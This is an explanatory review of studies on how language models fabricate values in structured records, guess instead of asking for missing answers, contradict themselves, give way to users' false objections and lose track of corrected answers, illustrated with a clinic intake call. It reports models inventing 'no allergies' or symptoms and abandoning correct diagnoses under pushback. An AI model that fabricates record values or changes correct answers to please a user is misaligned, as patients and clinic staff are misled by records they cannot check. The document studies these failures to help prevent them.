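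PhantomFill is the work of one independent researcher, Usman, and each percentage comes from 10 to 53 trials on synthetic English inputs. Usman reached the commercial models through command-line tools that may add hidden instructions. The likes are weak evidence of approval, so calling the reaction "positive" is a little less baseless than recording "no allergies" for someone who was never asked. The models were reading posts and tickets, with nobody available to answer questions. Usman expects medical records to produce the same results but has not tested them.

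Models fabricated less often in tests on medical forms. The Llama model on the Turin notes correctly wrote "unknown" for about 94% of the items that had no value, while a Llama model of the same size in PhantomFill fabricated in every trial with escape values. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms. The best model correctly recognised 93% of empty fields, and most recognised at least 85%.

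The design of the Turin study may explain some of the difference. Kaczmarek and colleagues asked about each item separately, and most of the 134 items were unrelated to the note. Usman's models filled in several related fields at once, all about a subject that the input hinted at. The clinic's allergies field probably falls between these two cases. Nothing in the call relates to allergies, but "none" is such a common answer that a model could easily supply it by default.

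A cautious model can also miss values that are present. The Llama model gave the correct value for only 43% of the items that had one, and Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it as biased towards "unknown". A model that never enters anything could get a perfect score if developers measure only fabrication, so they have to measure omissions as well.

Clinicians have reported similar errors from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, surveyed clinicians after a trial at an Australian health service. Of the 43 who replied, 47% had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those saw them frequently. The invented details included drug allergies, medications and smoking status that nobody had discussed.

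This figure counts a clinician who saw one error the same as one who saw several, so it is not a rate per note across the trial's 7,499 consultations. A senior clinician compared 18 AI-written notes with the transcripts and gave them an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. But even a doctor who was in the room may not remember enough to catch a mistake. One told the researchers, "I'm just trusting what it wrote down". Staff who read an interviewer model's record usually have no memory of the conversation to check it against.

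### Guessing when the model could ask

During an interview, the model can ask for what is missing. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how often models do this, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a well-known test of how models operate software. To buy shares, for example, a model must specify the stock and the number of shares. In some test conversations, the user leaves out a necessary value and the model is supposed to ask for it. Each of these conversations has a matching version in which the request is complete.

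Liu and Han scored each model on 223 such pairs by averaging two rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{request complete}] + \Pr[\text{holds back} \mid \text{something missing}]\big)$$

A model scores 50% if it always acts or if it never acts. GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 80.7%. In about half of the pairs, the missing item was a software tool, which the model could sometimes legitimately work around. The cases with a missing value are more like an unanswered interview field. In those, GPT-5.4 went ahead without asking 11.4% of the time, and the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B did so 21.7% of the time.

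The leaderboard does not score this decision. Its scoring program skips the turn on which the model should ask, and its scripted user never replies to the model's questions. The maintainers added a check for that turn in 2024 but removed it after eight days.

Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 to act and not ask. It then went ahead without the missing value in 22.8% of cases, twice as often as before. Its official score in that category still rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, mainly because it also worked more persistently on other turns. A company that tunes its model for this leaderboard therefore has a reason to discourage questions. Usman suspects a similar imbalance in training, where developers treat correct format as a strict requirement and admitting ignorance as only a preference. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study examined how companies train their models.

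Instructions can also make a model less likely to guess. When Liu and Han told Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing, the share of cases in which it went ahead despite a missing value fell from 21.7% to 12.0%. The instruction in PhantomFill may have failed with required fields because the model had no acceptable way to follow it. An interviewer model can ask the person for the value, at least until the call ends.

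### Wording that leaks from the instructions

A fabricated value can also come from the instructions. The model receives the instructions and the transcript as one text, and it can fill a field with something from the instructions as if the respondent had said it.

Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, found this problem in summaries of research interviews. They gave 11 open-weight models transcripts in which trained research assistants asked people about 15 kinds of symptom. For each kind, the prompt contained a definition, guidance on scoring and an instruction to rely strictly on explicit evidence. The model had to score severity and frequency as whole numbers from 0 to 6 and write a summary of three to five sentences. It could mention in the summary that evidence was lacking, but neither score had an option for this.

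Two experts checked a random tenth of the summaries written by the best model, Llama 3.3 70B. Of the summaries they checked, 2.7% contained invented statements that affected the scoring. Most of these statements described a symptom as distressing or as interfering with daily life. The wording came from the scoring guidance, and the participants had not reported anything like it. The experts counted only inventions that affected the scoring, so the share of summaries with any invented content may be higher.

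Zhu and colleagues also tried adding relevant example cases from a clinical manual to the prompt. This did not improve the results, and the models sometimes attributed symptoms from the examples to the participant.

A model may fill an unanswered field with an example from the field's description. Suppose the clinic's schema describes the allergies field as "drug allergies, for example penicillin". The word "penicillin" is then in the model's input on every call, and the model could record it for a caller who never said it. An escape value may not prevent this error, because the example appears to answer the question. Requiring an evidence span would help, provided that the software accepts only words the caller spoke.

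### The allergies field with and without an escape

Suppose first that the clinic's schema makes allergies a required yes/no field. The interviewer model has ended the call without asking about them, so the extraction model finds nothing in the transcript. It can do one of three things:

- It enters "no". The record passes every check of the format, and the clinic assumes that the caller said she has no allergies.
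- It enters "yes". This is just as unfounded but less dangerous, since staff will probably ask what she is allergic to and discover the mistake.
- It refuses to fill in the form. This is the only honest result, but the software treats it as an error and may discard the other four fields. With constrained decoding, even this option disappears.

Suppose the field also allows "not asked". The model can then record what happened and keep the rest of the record. Staff will know to ring her after four o'clock and ask. If the software checks the record before the call ends, the model can ask her itself.

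This works only if the model uses the new option. The clinic can check by running test calls that skip the allergy question and counting how often the model records "not asked." It also needs test calls in which the caller does answer, in case the model records "not asked" too often and omits real allergies.

"Not asked" should also be separate from "doesn't know" and "declined to answer". If every unfilled field had the same symbol, like the one Mukherjee and colleagues use, the clinic would not know why the allergies field is empty. If nobody asked, one question will probably be enough to fill it, but if the caller doesn't know, someone may have to look through her medical records or arrange a test.

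## When the model contradicts itself

A fabricated "no allergies" conflicts with nothing else in the clinic call, so comparing one part of the conversation with another won't reveal it. Other errors leave two versions to compare, because the model produced one answer and then a different one. This can happen in three ways during an interview:

- The model makes two incompatible statements in one conversation. It reads back six months and later speaks of five. If the caller says "yes" to a question that contains the wrong figure, the transcript seems to support both, and the extraction step can pick either.
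- The extraction step produces two different records from one transcript. One run enters "none" under medicines and another enters "blood-pressure tablets". A clinic normally runs the extraction once, so chance decides which record it files.
- The model reverses a correct position because the respondent pushed back. It explains that tablets she stopped on Monday belong in the medicines field, she replies that she doesn't take anything, and it enters "none". The record then looks as if she had corrected a mistake.

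### Writing the same sentence twice

An early method for finding self-contradictions comes from Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects, 360 descriptions in all, and then went through each one sentence by sentence:

1. A small program picks out a fact from the sentence and splits it into three parts, such as "he", "was born" and "1955".
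2. The model that wrote the description sees the text up to that point and the fact with its last part blank. It writes a new sentence that fills the gap. For the researcher William T. Freeman, ChatGPT had first written 1955 and now wrote 1960.
3. An analyser model, which can be the same model with a different prompt, explains whether the two sentences conflict and then answers yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the analyser rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting detail. Freeman's entry then says only that he was born in the United States.
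5. The program repeats these steps, three times in the experiments, and deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

The method worked better with the blank than when the prompt gave the model more of the original sentence or just asked it to continue the text.

When two of a model's sentences contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so the error can be detected without an outside source. The contradiction doesn't show which sentence is false, however, and in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false.

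The method found contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences and up to 22.9% of those from Vicuna, the weakest model. ChatGPT, used as the analyser, detected contradictions with an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pairs that really conflict, with recall, the share of real conflicts that the analyser flags. Rewriting removed 76.3% to 89.5% of the contradictions.

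These models are long out of date. The percentages measure conflicts between a sentence the model wrote and another it might have written in the same place, so a reader would have seen only one of the two. The closest equivalent in an interview is running the extraction twice. The percentages don't show how often different parts of the same description contradicted each other, which Mündler and colleagues left to future work.

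The rewriting step is also a poor fit for records. An encyclopedia reader loses little when a doubtful birth date is removed, but if the clinic's software deleted the number of months because two runs disagreed, the record would be missing an answer the caller had given clearly. The software can usually resolve the disagreement by checking the transcript, or by asking the caller while she is still on the line.

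### Consistency in newer models

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model's answers to different questions contradicted each other. They asked 12 models to compare pairs of things, for example to say which of two people was born first. A model contradicts itself if it puts A before B, B before C and C before A.

To score this, they drew an arrow for each answer and looked for an order in which most arrows point forward. With $N$ people and $E_{\text{rev}}$ as the set of arrows that still point backward, the inconsistency score is

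$$I = \frac{|E_{\text{rev}}|}{N(N-1)/2},$$

which is zero for a fully consistent model. For 20 recent public figures, GPT-4o scored 1.07% and the reasoning model o4-mini 3.68%. (A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.) For 20 older and mostly obscure figures, the scores rose to 13.68% and 14.74%. Much of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from not knowing the dates.

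Another task in the same paper is closer to an interview because the prompt supplies the facts. The models read ten statements about a family of 11 people and had to work out the other relationships. GPT-4o got 13.73% of them wrong and o4-mini got 1.96% wrong. DeepSeek-R1 got 9.80% wrong and described the same person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models notice contradictions in what they are given. The prompt described an invented map in a way that could not be true, and asked for the position of one place relative to another. The model could reply that the information was inconsistent. Across 380 samples, the models did so at very different rates:

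| Model | Contradictory inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.47% |
| GPT-4o | 15.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.42% |
| o1-mini | 91.32% |
| o4-mini | 98.95% |

Every input was contradictory, so the table doesn't measure false alarms, and a model that always replied "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. The 380 samples may also be less varied than they sound, since 20 places form exactly 380 ordered pairs and the questions could all concern one map. Still, o4-mini flagged almost every contradiction in its input but contradicted itself about historical dates. One likely reason is that the date questions seem to have been separate requests, so the model's earlier answers were not in its input. An interviewer model has the whole conversation in its input and could in principle check it for contradictions.

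*VISTA* (2025) tested models on dialogues in which one model-written turn contradicted an earlier one. Giving the checking model the full dialogue, instead of isolated claims, raised the F1 score by 61.2 points in one comparison. One model caught 94.4% of the contradictions, but only 51.9% of the turns it flagged were contradictory, so high recall alone did not mean that a model detected contradictions well.

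*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder task. Each of 21 models read two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and had to pick the better conversation, locate the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but self-contradiction was only one of seven types, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a model detects it. The study's definition of self-contradiction is still useful because it includes a later turn that contradicts an earlier one by shifting a qualifier. The clinic's model would make this error if it asked about medicines "in the past month" and later confirmed that the caller "takes no medicines".

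### Taking back a wrong answer

If the interviewer model says "five months" after the caller has corrected the figure to six, the model could still correct itself in the next sentence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) measures how often models do this without prompting.

Researchers asked language models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked separately, in this case, where Clinton was born. Then they placed the wrong answer in the model's own turn and let the model continue writing.

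The three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, took back between 1.5% and 25.8% of these answers, depending on the model and the set of questions. The answers they took back were wrong at least 77% of the time.

To find out why retraction was so rare, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, using true and false answers to unrelated questions. The classifier's score, which they call the model's momentary belief, predicted whether a model would retract its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations towards "false" made the models retract over 70% of all answers, including correct ones, while shifting them towards "true" almost stopped retractions. So a model can have the right birthplace available and still treat its own wrong answer as true just after writing it.

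One of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B, often stopped writing right after the name. Adding the word "is", which forced it to continue, raised its retraction rate from 26% to 57% on one set of questions but had no such effect on the other. Fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour worked better, raising the rates to 85% and 90%, but about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's retractions on the first set were of correct answers.

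Yang and Jia asked about world knowledge and excluded reasoning models, which they note retract frequently, so a current interviewer model may well do better. But the gap between the two ways of asking suggests an easy precaution, which is to use a separate request to compare the model's latest statement with the transcript, rather than relying on the model to correct itself while generating a reply.

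### Giving way to the respondent

An interviewer model should change the number of months when the caller says she miscounted, because she is the best source for that field. That isn't true of what the medicines field covers or which illness fits a set of symptoms, so the model should not change those answers because of an objection that adds no new information.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) isolated this kind of pressure. Nine models read 1,391 medical cases in the patient's own words and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then replied for three turns without adding any symptoms. In some conversations it insisted on a plausible, unrelated or invented wrong diagnosis. In others it only expressed doubt, and in a control condition it asked a neutral question. The researchers repeated each conversation five times.

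On average, the models adopted the patient's false belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. They changed their leading diagnosis more often, in 42.7%, because they often moved to a third option that nobody had suggested. When they met with doubt but no alternative diagnosis, they changed it in 65.0%.

The two commercial models did better than most, but when the patient suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. They changed their leading diagnosis in 29.5% and 41.5% of conversations, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

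On balance, these changes made the models less accurate, although some may have been sensible corrections of a wrong first diagnosis. On the easier of the two sets of cases, a plausible wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy by between 11 and 32 percentage points, and that of the two commercial models by about 12 each. Even when the models had rated their confidence in a diagnosis 5 out of 5, they abandoned it after mere disagreement in 26.7% to 93.5% of conversations.

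*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. The researchers varied who the user claimed to be, what evidence the user cited, whether the false claim came before or after the model's answer, and whether the prompt contained the verified answer.

The models reversed a correct answer in 6.99% of trials when users challenged it, and endorsed the false claim in 2.53% when it was already in the opening question. Reversal rates ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

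Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Ping and colleagues used a single challenge and counted only answers that were initially correct. Manoranjan and colleagues used three rounds of pressure on diagnoses that were often uncertain, and switched off the models' reasoning modes. An interviewer model judging something uncertain, such as the urgency of a complaint, is closer to the second situation.

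Two of Ping and colleagues' details matter for interviews:

- The user's claimed role had a large effect. Models gave way in 9.01% of challenges from supposed physicians and 5.05% from laypeople. A caller who mentions that she is a doctor may therefore get a different record from one who says the same things without a title.
- Having the correct answer in the prompt reduced reversals only from 7.80% to 6.30%. The clinic can put its definition of the medicines field in the model's instructions, but it can't assume that the model will keep to it when a caller objects.

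Fake evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in an opening question but, surprisingly, less likely to give up an answer they had already given. Ping and colleagues found from the models' written reasoning that the models examined the evidence more closely in the second case. An unsupported "No, that's wrong" was more effective at getting models to abandon an answer, as it was in the diagnosis study. When a person objects this way in an interview, the model should ask what is wrong before changing any value.

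### Two records from one transcript

Even without a respondent to push back, a model can produce different records from the same transcript on separate runs. This is because it usually chooses each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated.

*The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* describes a test in which GPT-4 extracted patients' other illnesses from each medical report ten times. All ten results were identical for 73.6% of the reports. For one patient, GPT-4 recorded the lung disease COPD as present five times and absent five times. The same report called the patient an "active smoker" who had quit a month earlier, and ambiguous wording like this can produce unstable values.

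Recent commercial models still give different answers to the same prompt. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested 14 commercial deployments. None returned the same output every time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. One prompt, run five times on the same day, asked whether a study had used enough glucose meters and measurements. Two runs gave opposite answers, and the other three replied that they could not determine the answer.

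A model's runs can have similar overall scores and still contradict each other on individual labels. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* compared three runs with similar accuracy. Any two of them agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 labels, so each pair differed on 14 to 20 labels.

Some developers run the extraction several times and use the variation as a check. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) gives a number extracted from a research paper "high" confidence only if every run returned exactly the same value and the source explicitly states that value for the right group of patients.

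### What repeated extraction can catch

Suppose that each run enters one particular false value with probability $p$ and the true value otherwise, and that the runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the first is false and the second true, or the reverse. Each of these has probability $p(1-p)$, so

$$\Pr(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p).$$

With $n$ runs, there is no disagreement only if all of them are false or all are true:

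$$\Pr(\text{any disagreement}) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

| $p$ | Two runs disagree | Five runs show any disagreement | Most of five runs are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $p = 0.1$, five runs disagree in about 41% of cases, and a majority vote almost always picks the true value. At $p = 0.9$, they disagree just as often, but the vote almost always picks the false value. Checking the field when runs disagree is therefore safer than letting the majority decide. At $p = 1$, the runs always agree, so adding more runs can't reveal the error.

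A clinic will have both random and repeatable errors. Imagine 100 calls in which the model gets a field wrong with probability 0.1, and another ten in which it always gets it wrong. A single run produces 20 wrong values on average. If the clinic runs the extraction twice and reviews every disagreement, it will review 18 calls on average. It will miss one random error and all ten repeatable ones, so the check removes nine of the 20 errors.

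The calculation also assumes that one of the two values is true. In the earlier example of a required yes/no allergies field, the model wrote "no" with probability 80% and "yes" with probability 20%, though nobody had asked the caller about allergies. Five runs would all give the same answer about a third of the time, but nothing the caller said would support it.

### Errors that repeat

Some causes of repeatable errors are easy to see in an interview. If a form has no escape value, the model can fabricate the same value in every run. If the speech-to-text system wrote "sixteen" for "six", every run reads the same wrong transcript. A misleading field description also affects every run.

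Models also repeat mistakes without such an obvious cause. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 further answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or more.

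Tan and colleagues then measured how well an agreement-based method could separate wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in extraction from financial documents, where many errors recurred on every run.

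Reasoning may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. A reasoning model may make fewer errors, but agreement between its runs is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

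In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Terra generally agreed with each other more than with the human reference answers. But disagreement sometimes exposed a badly defined field. When a police officer had stopped someone for erratic driving, both people and models disagreed about whether to record suspected intoxication or a traffic violation. The clinic's medicines field could cause similar disagreement if its description left out the rule about the past month.

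Using a different model for the second extraction can catch some errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, but those questions tested general knowledge. Two models that must fill in the same required field from the same transcript may well make the same error, because the form causes it.

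Changing the task can help more in that case. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes a system that makes two requests about each document, one for the value of every field and one for whatever relevant values the document contains. If only the first request produces a value, the system lowers its confidence in that value. For the clinic call, the first request might return "none" for allergies on every run, but the second should return nothing about allergies because the caller never mentioned them.

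## How models lose track of corrected answers

Running the extraction twice would probably not catch the wrong number of months in the clinic call. The caller did say "five", and that number is wrong only because she corrected it a moment later.

A language model working from the transcript has no step that overwrites the old value. Each time it writes, it uses the whole conversation so far, in which the caller says both "five" and "six", and has to determine which number applies. It may use the right number in its reply to her but the wrong one in the record.

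A correction also cannot change how these models process the text before it. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend only on that token and earlier ones. The activations for "five" are therefore the same whether or not the caller later corrects herself. The model can take the correction into account only from that point onward.

### Finding both values inside the model

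Dokme and Heck looked for old and new values inside eight open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2). The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters. The conversations came from two standard collections, MultiWOZ and SGD, in which users look for services such as restaurants and hotels and sometimes change their minds.

The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They took 304 cases from SGD in which a user had changed a value, and used the probe to classify a given mention as containing the old value or the new one. Depending on the model, the probe correctly identified the old value at its original mention in 86.8% to 89.8% of cases and the new value at its own mention in 88.5% to 94.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both values therefore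 remain available in the activations after the change.

Probes could identify a value with at least 96% accuracy at the words where the user stated it. Three turns later, just before the model wrote a database search, they could do so only 18% to 31% of the time, although they could still identify fairly well which fields were relevant. The models seem to carry forward a list of relevant fields and retrieve the values from the user's words when needed. After a correction, those words include both the original value and the corrected one, in different places.

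The probes could barely identify which of the two values was current, but some of the models could. Dokme and Heck wrote pairs of dialogues that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue showing which value applied. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right value in both dialogues, so a model that ignored the cue would score zero. Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 2.7% of the pairs and Llama 3.1 70B on 72.1%.

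### Hiding the old answer

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Dokme and Heck used masking. A language model draws on earlier words through a mechanism called attention, and masking blocks attention to chosen words. If the output changes, the model was using those words.

They built 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. In both dialogues of a pair, the user gave the same value, $v_1$, at the same point. In one dialogue $v_1$ stayed current, and in the other $v_2$ replaced it. The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured $v_1$ with

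$$z = \log P(v_1) - \log P(v_2),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each value. Masking the mention of $v_1$ lowered $z$ by an average of 14.66 when $v_1$ was current and by 6.31 when it had been superseded. If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 6.31 makes the old value about 550 times less likely relative to the new one.

Some drop was likely in both cases because masking hid the only mention of $v_1$, but the difference between the two drops shows that a correction weakens the old answer's influence without removing it.

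The correction's advantage also faded as the conversation went on. At the turn where the user changed the value, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. These comparisons cover only the first mention of each value, and a model may also draw on later repetitions.

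The most direct evidence comes from errors the models made on their own. Dokme and Heck took cases where a model had searched with an outdated value, hid the old mention and ran the same step again. This repaired 17 of 28 errors (61%) by Qwen2.5 7B and 47 of 121 (39%) by Llama 3.1 8B, while hiding random or unrelated text repaired only 7% to 11%. This shows that the old answer caused many of these errors. Hiding it isn't a practical remedy, though, because the researchers had to know beforehand which value was out of date.

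### Append, select, deploy

Dokme and Heck divide the handling of a correction into three steps, which are easy to follow in the clinic call:

1. **Append.** The caller says that she counted wrong and it is six. The transcript now contains "six" as well as "five".
2. **Select.** The model has to work out from "counted wrong" that six replaces five.
3. **Deploy.** The number six has to reach the record. A model can reply "Six months, thank you" and still write 5 in the field, or leave it empty.

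To see where values get lost, the researchers examined searches in which a model had left out something the user wanted. Qwen2.5 7B did this 687 times. In 230 cases, the probe detected no sign that the model was treating the field as relevant. In 38, the model favoured a wrong value. In 197, it treated the field as relevant and didn't favour a wrong value, but still left the field out. The other 222 were unclear.

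The researchers then wrote the name of the missing field into the search and let the model continue. This repaired 93% of the 197 deployment failures but only 13% of the cases in which the model favoured a wrong value. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern at lower rates, 49% and 4%.

A form with required fields does something similar, because the model has to write every field name. Required fields may therefore recover answers that the respondent gave but the model would have left out, though they also encourage the model to invent values for unanswered questions. They do little to help when the model has picked the wrong one of two answers.

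### A controller that edits the model's searches

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build a controller, a small program that checks each search before it runs. A probe estimates the probability that each field belongs in the search. The controller proposes adding a missing field if this probability is above 70% and deleting an included one if it is below 50%. It takes values from the user's words, and it won't delete anything those words still support. It replaces an existing value only if the user later gave a different one and signalled the change with a recognisable cue.

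The researchers tested the controller with five of the models and 1,000 simulated users per model. For comparison, they had the model write out the full dialogue state before each search, and trained a separate small model, T5, to do the same.

| Method | Searches exactly right | Tasks completed | Correct searches left correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% |
| Model writes out the state, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
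| Separately trained T5 | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% |
| Searches built from the true state | 98.3% | 42.3% | |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exact searches and, unlike the other methods, rarely made a correct search incorrect. Even with near-perfect searches, only 42.3% of tasks were completed, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.

The controller is less effective at correcting superseded values than it appears from the table. It restored 83.3% of the values that the model had failed to write, but only 13.1% of those for which the model favoured a wrong value, so most of its benefit probably came from supplying missing values. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

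### Information given in pieces

A model can also keep using a value it assumed before the user mentioned the subject. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured the effect by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A simulated user first asked how long until Jay would be ready for a snowball fight, then revealed at most one more fact per turn. A model that answers before it learns about the melting gets three hours, and then has to abandon that answer because the correct one is five.

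The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, issuing software commands, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three formats. When the pieces came together in one list, the models kept 95.1% of the score they got with the original instruction. When the pieces came one at a time, their scores fell by an average of 39%. The loss therefore comes from spreading the information over a conversation. The 39% figure may be an underestimate, because a model could answer several times during a conversation and was scored on its best attempt.

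Laban and Hayashi split the loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores from ten runs of one instruction, aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ are

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Unreliability rose by 112% in conversations, while aptitude fell by 16%. The conference version by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), also titled *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reports a 15% fall in aptitude. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less reliably.

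Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures for tasks where answers are only right or wrong. A model that succeeds in two of ten runs scores 100 on both, and so does one that succeeds in eight. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot without changing aptitude.

Laban and Hayashi identify four likely causes. The models proposed complete answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied too heavily on those answers when new facts arrived. They gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and they wrote long replies that introduced more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were a third longer.

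GPT-4o averaged 93.0% on four of the tasks when it received complete instructions and 59.1% when it received the facts one at a time. Repeating the facts recovered only part of the difference. The score rose to 65.3% when the user repeated all earlier facts at every turn, and to 76.6% when the user restated them all once at the end. The wrong answers were still in the conversation, and the model evidently kept using them.

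The 39% drop can't be applied directly to interviews, because nobody told these models that the information would come in pieces, and they could attempt a solution at any point. An interviewer model has a record of which fields are still empty and no reason to guess early. GPT-5.5 made almost no mistakes on clean transcripts of FormBharo's enrolment calls, even though callers also gave their information in pieces. The drop is more relevant to an interviewer model that comments or gives advice before it has all the facts.

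### Newer models

Estimates for newer models vary widely. Laban's team repeated the tests with models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports a fall from 92.7% to 48.5% for GPT-5.2. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses of 13.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5.

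Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies caused its failures. They took finished conversations from five models, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Generating an answer again can change the result by chance, but in a smaller check with one model, removing the replies helped much more than trying again with the replies left in.

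Removing the model's earlier replies improved results on software commands by 22 points but worsened results on code by 13 points, presumably because the earlier replies in the code task contained useful work. In an interview, the model's turns contain the questions, and an answer like "six" means little without its question, so a clinic can't simply delete those turns before extraction. It could instead instruct the interviewer model not to add comments that repeat or guess at values.

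### Explicit corrections

Laban and Hayashi's simulated users added facts but never took any back. According to The Decoder, Laban expected that users who changed their minds would cause even steeper drops. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*.

They changed existing test questions into conversations with three kinds of change. The user could reveal a new detail, revise an earlier one or switch to a related task. To create a revision, they had the user first give a wrong value and later replace it with the one from the original question, so the original answer key still worked. GPT-5.5 achieved the following accuracy:

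| Changes during the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, complete question at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two new details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two task switches | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Two of each | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revisions alone did little harm. They changed scores by two to four points, which is small for tests with 50 to 200 questions, and the software repair score went up. Task switches did the most damage in arithmetic and database queries. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after one revision and 96% after two, but only 82% after two task switches.

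These results are much more encouraging than Dokme and Heck's, which came from older and mostly smaller models. But the simulated users introduced each change with a set phrase, which made the change easy to recognise. Real respondents may give a new number without saying that it replaces the old one.

### The change from five to six months

The correction in the clinic call is easy to catch because the caller makes it immediately and says that she counted wrong. If the clinic runs the extraction after every turn, as FormBharo does, a recent model will almost certainly record six.

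The error would be more likely if the clinic ran the extraction only at the end of the call. By then the caller would also have talked about medicines, her phone number and the pharmacy, and in some of Dokme and Heck's models the new value had lost its advantage over the old one after a few turns. The error would also be more likely if the interviewer model had remarked that many women feel tired "at five months", because the transcript would then contain the wrong number twice.

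The wording of a correction can also leave it unclear which answer the caller is changing. If she says "Actually, six" just after the question about medicines, she could mean six months or six medicines. The model has to identify the field before it can replace the value, and it should ask her if it can't tell which one she means.

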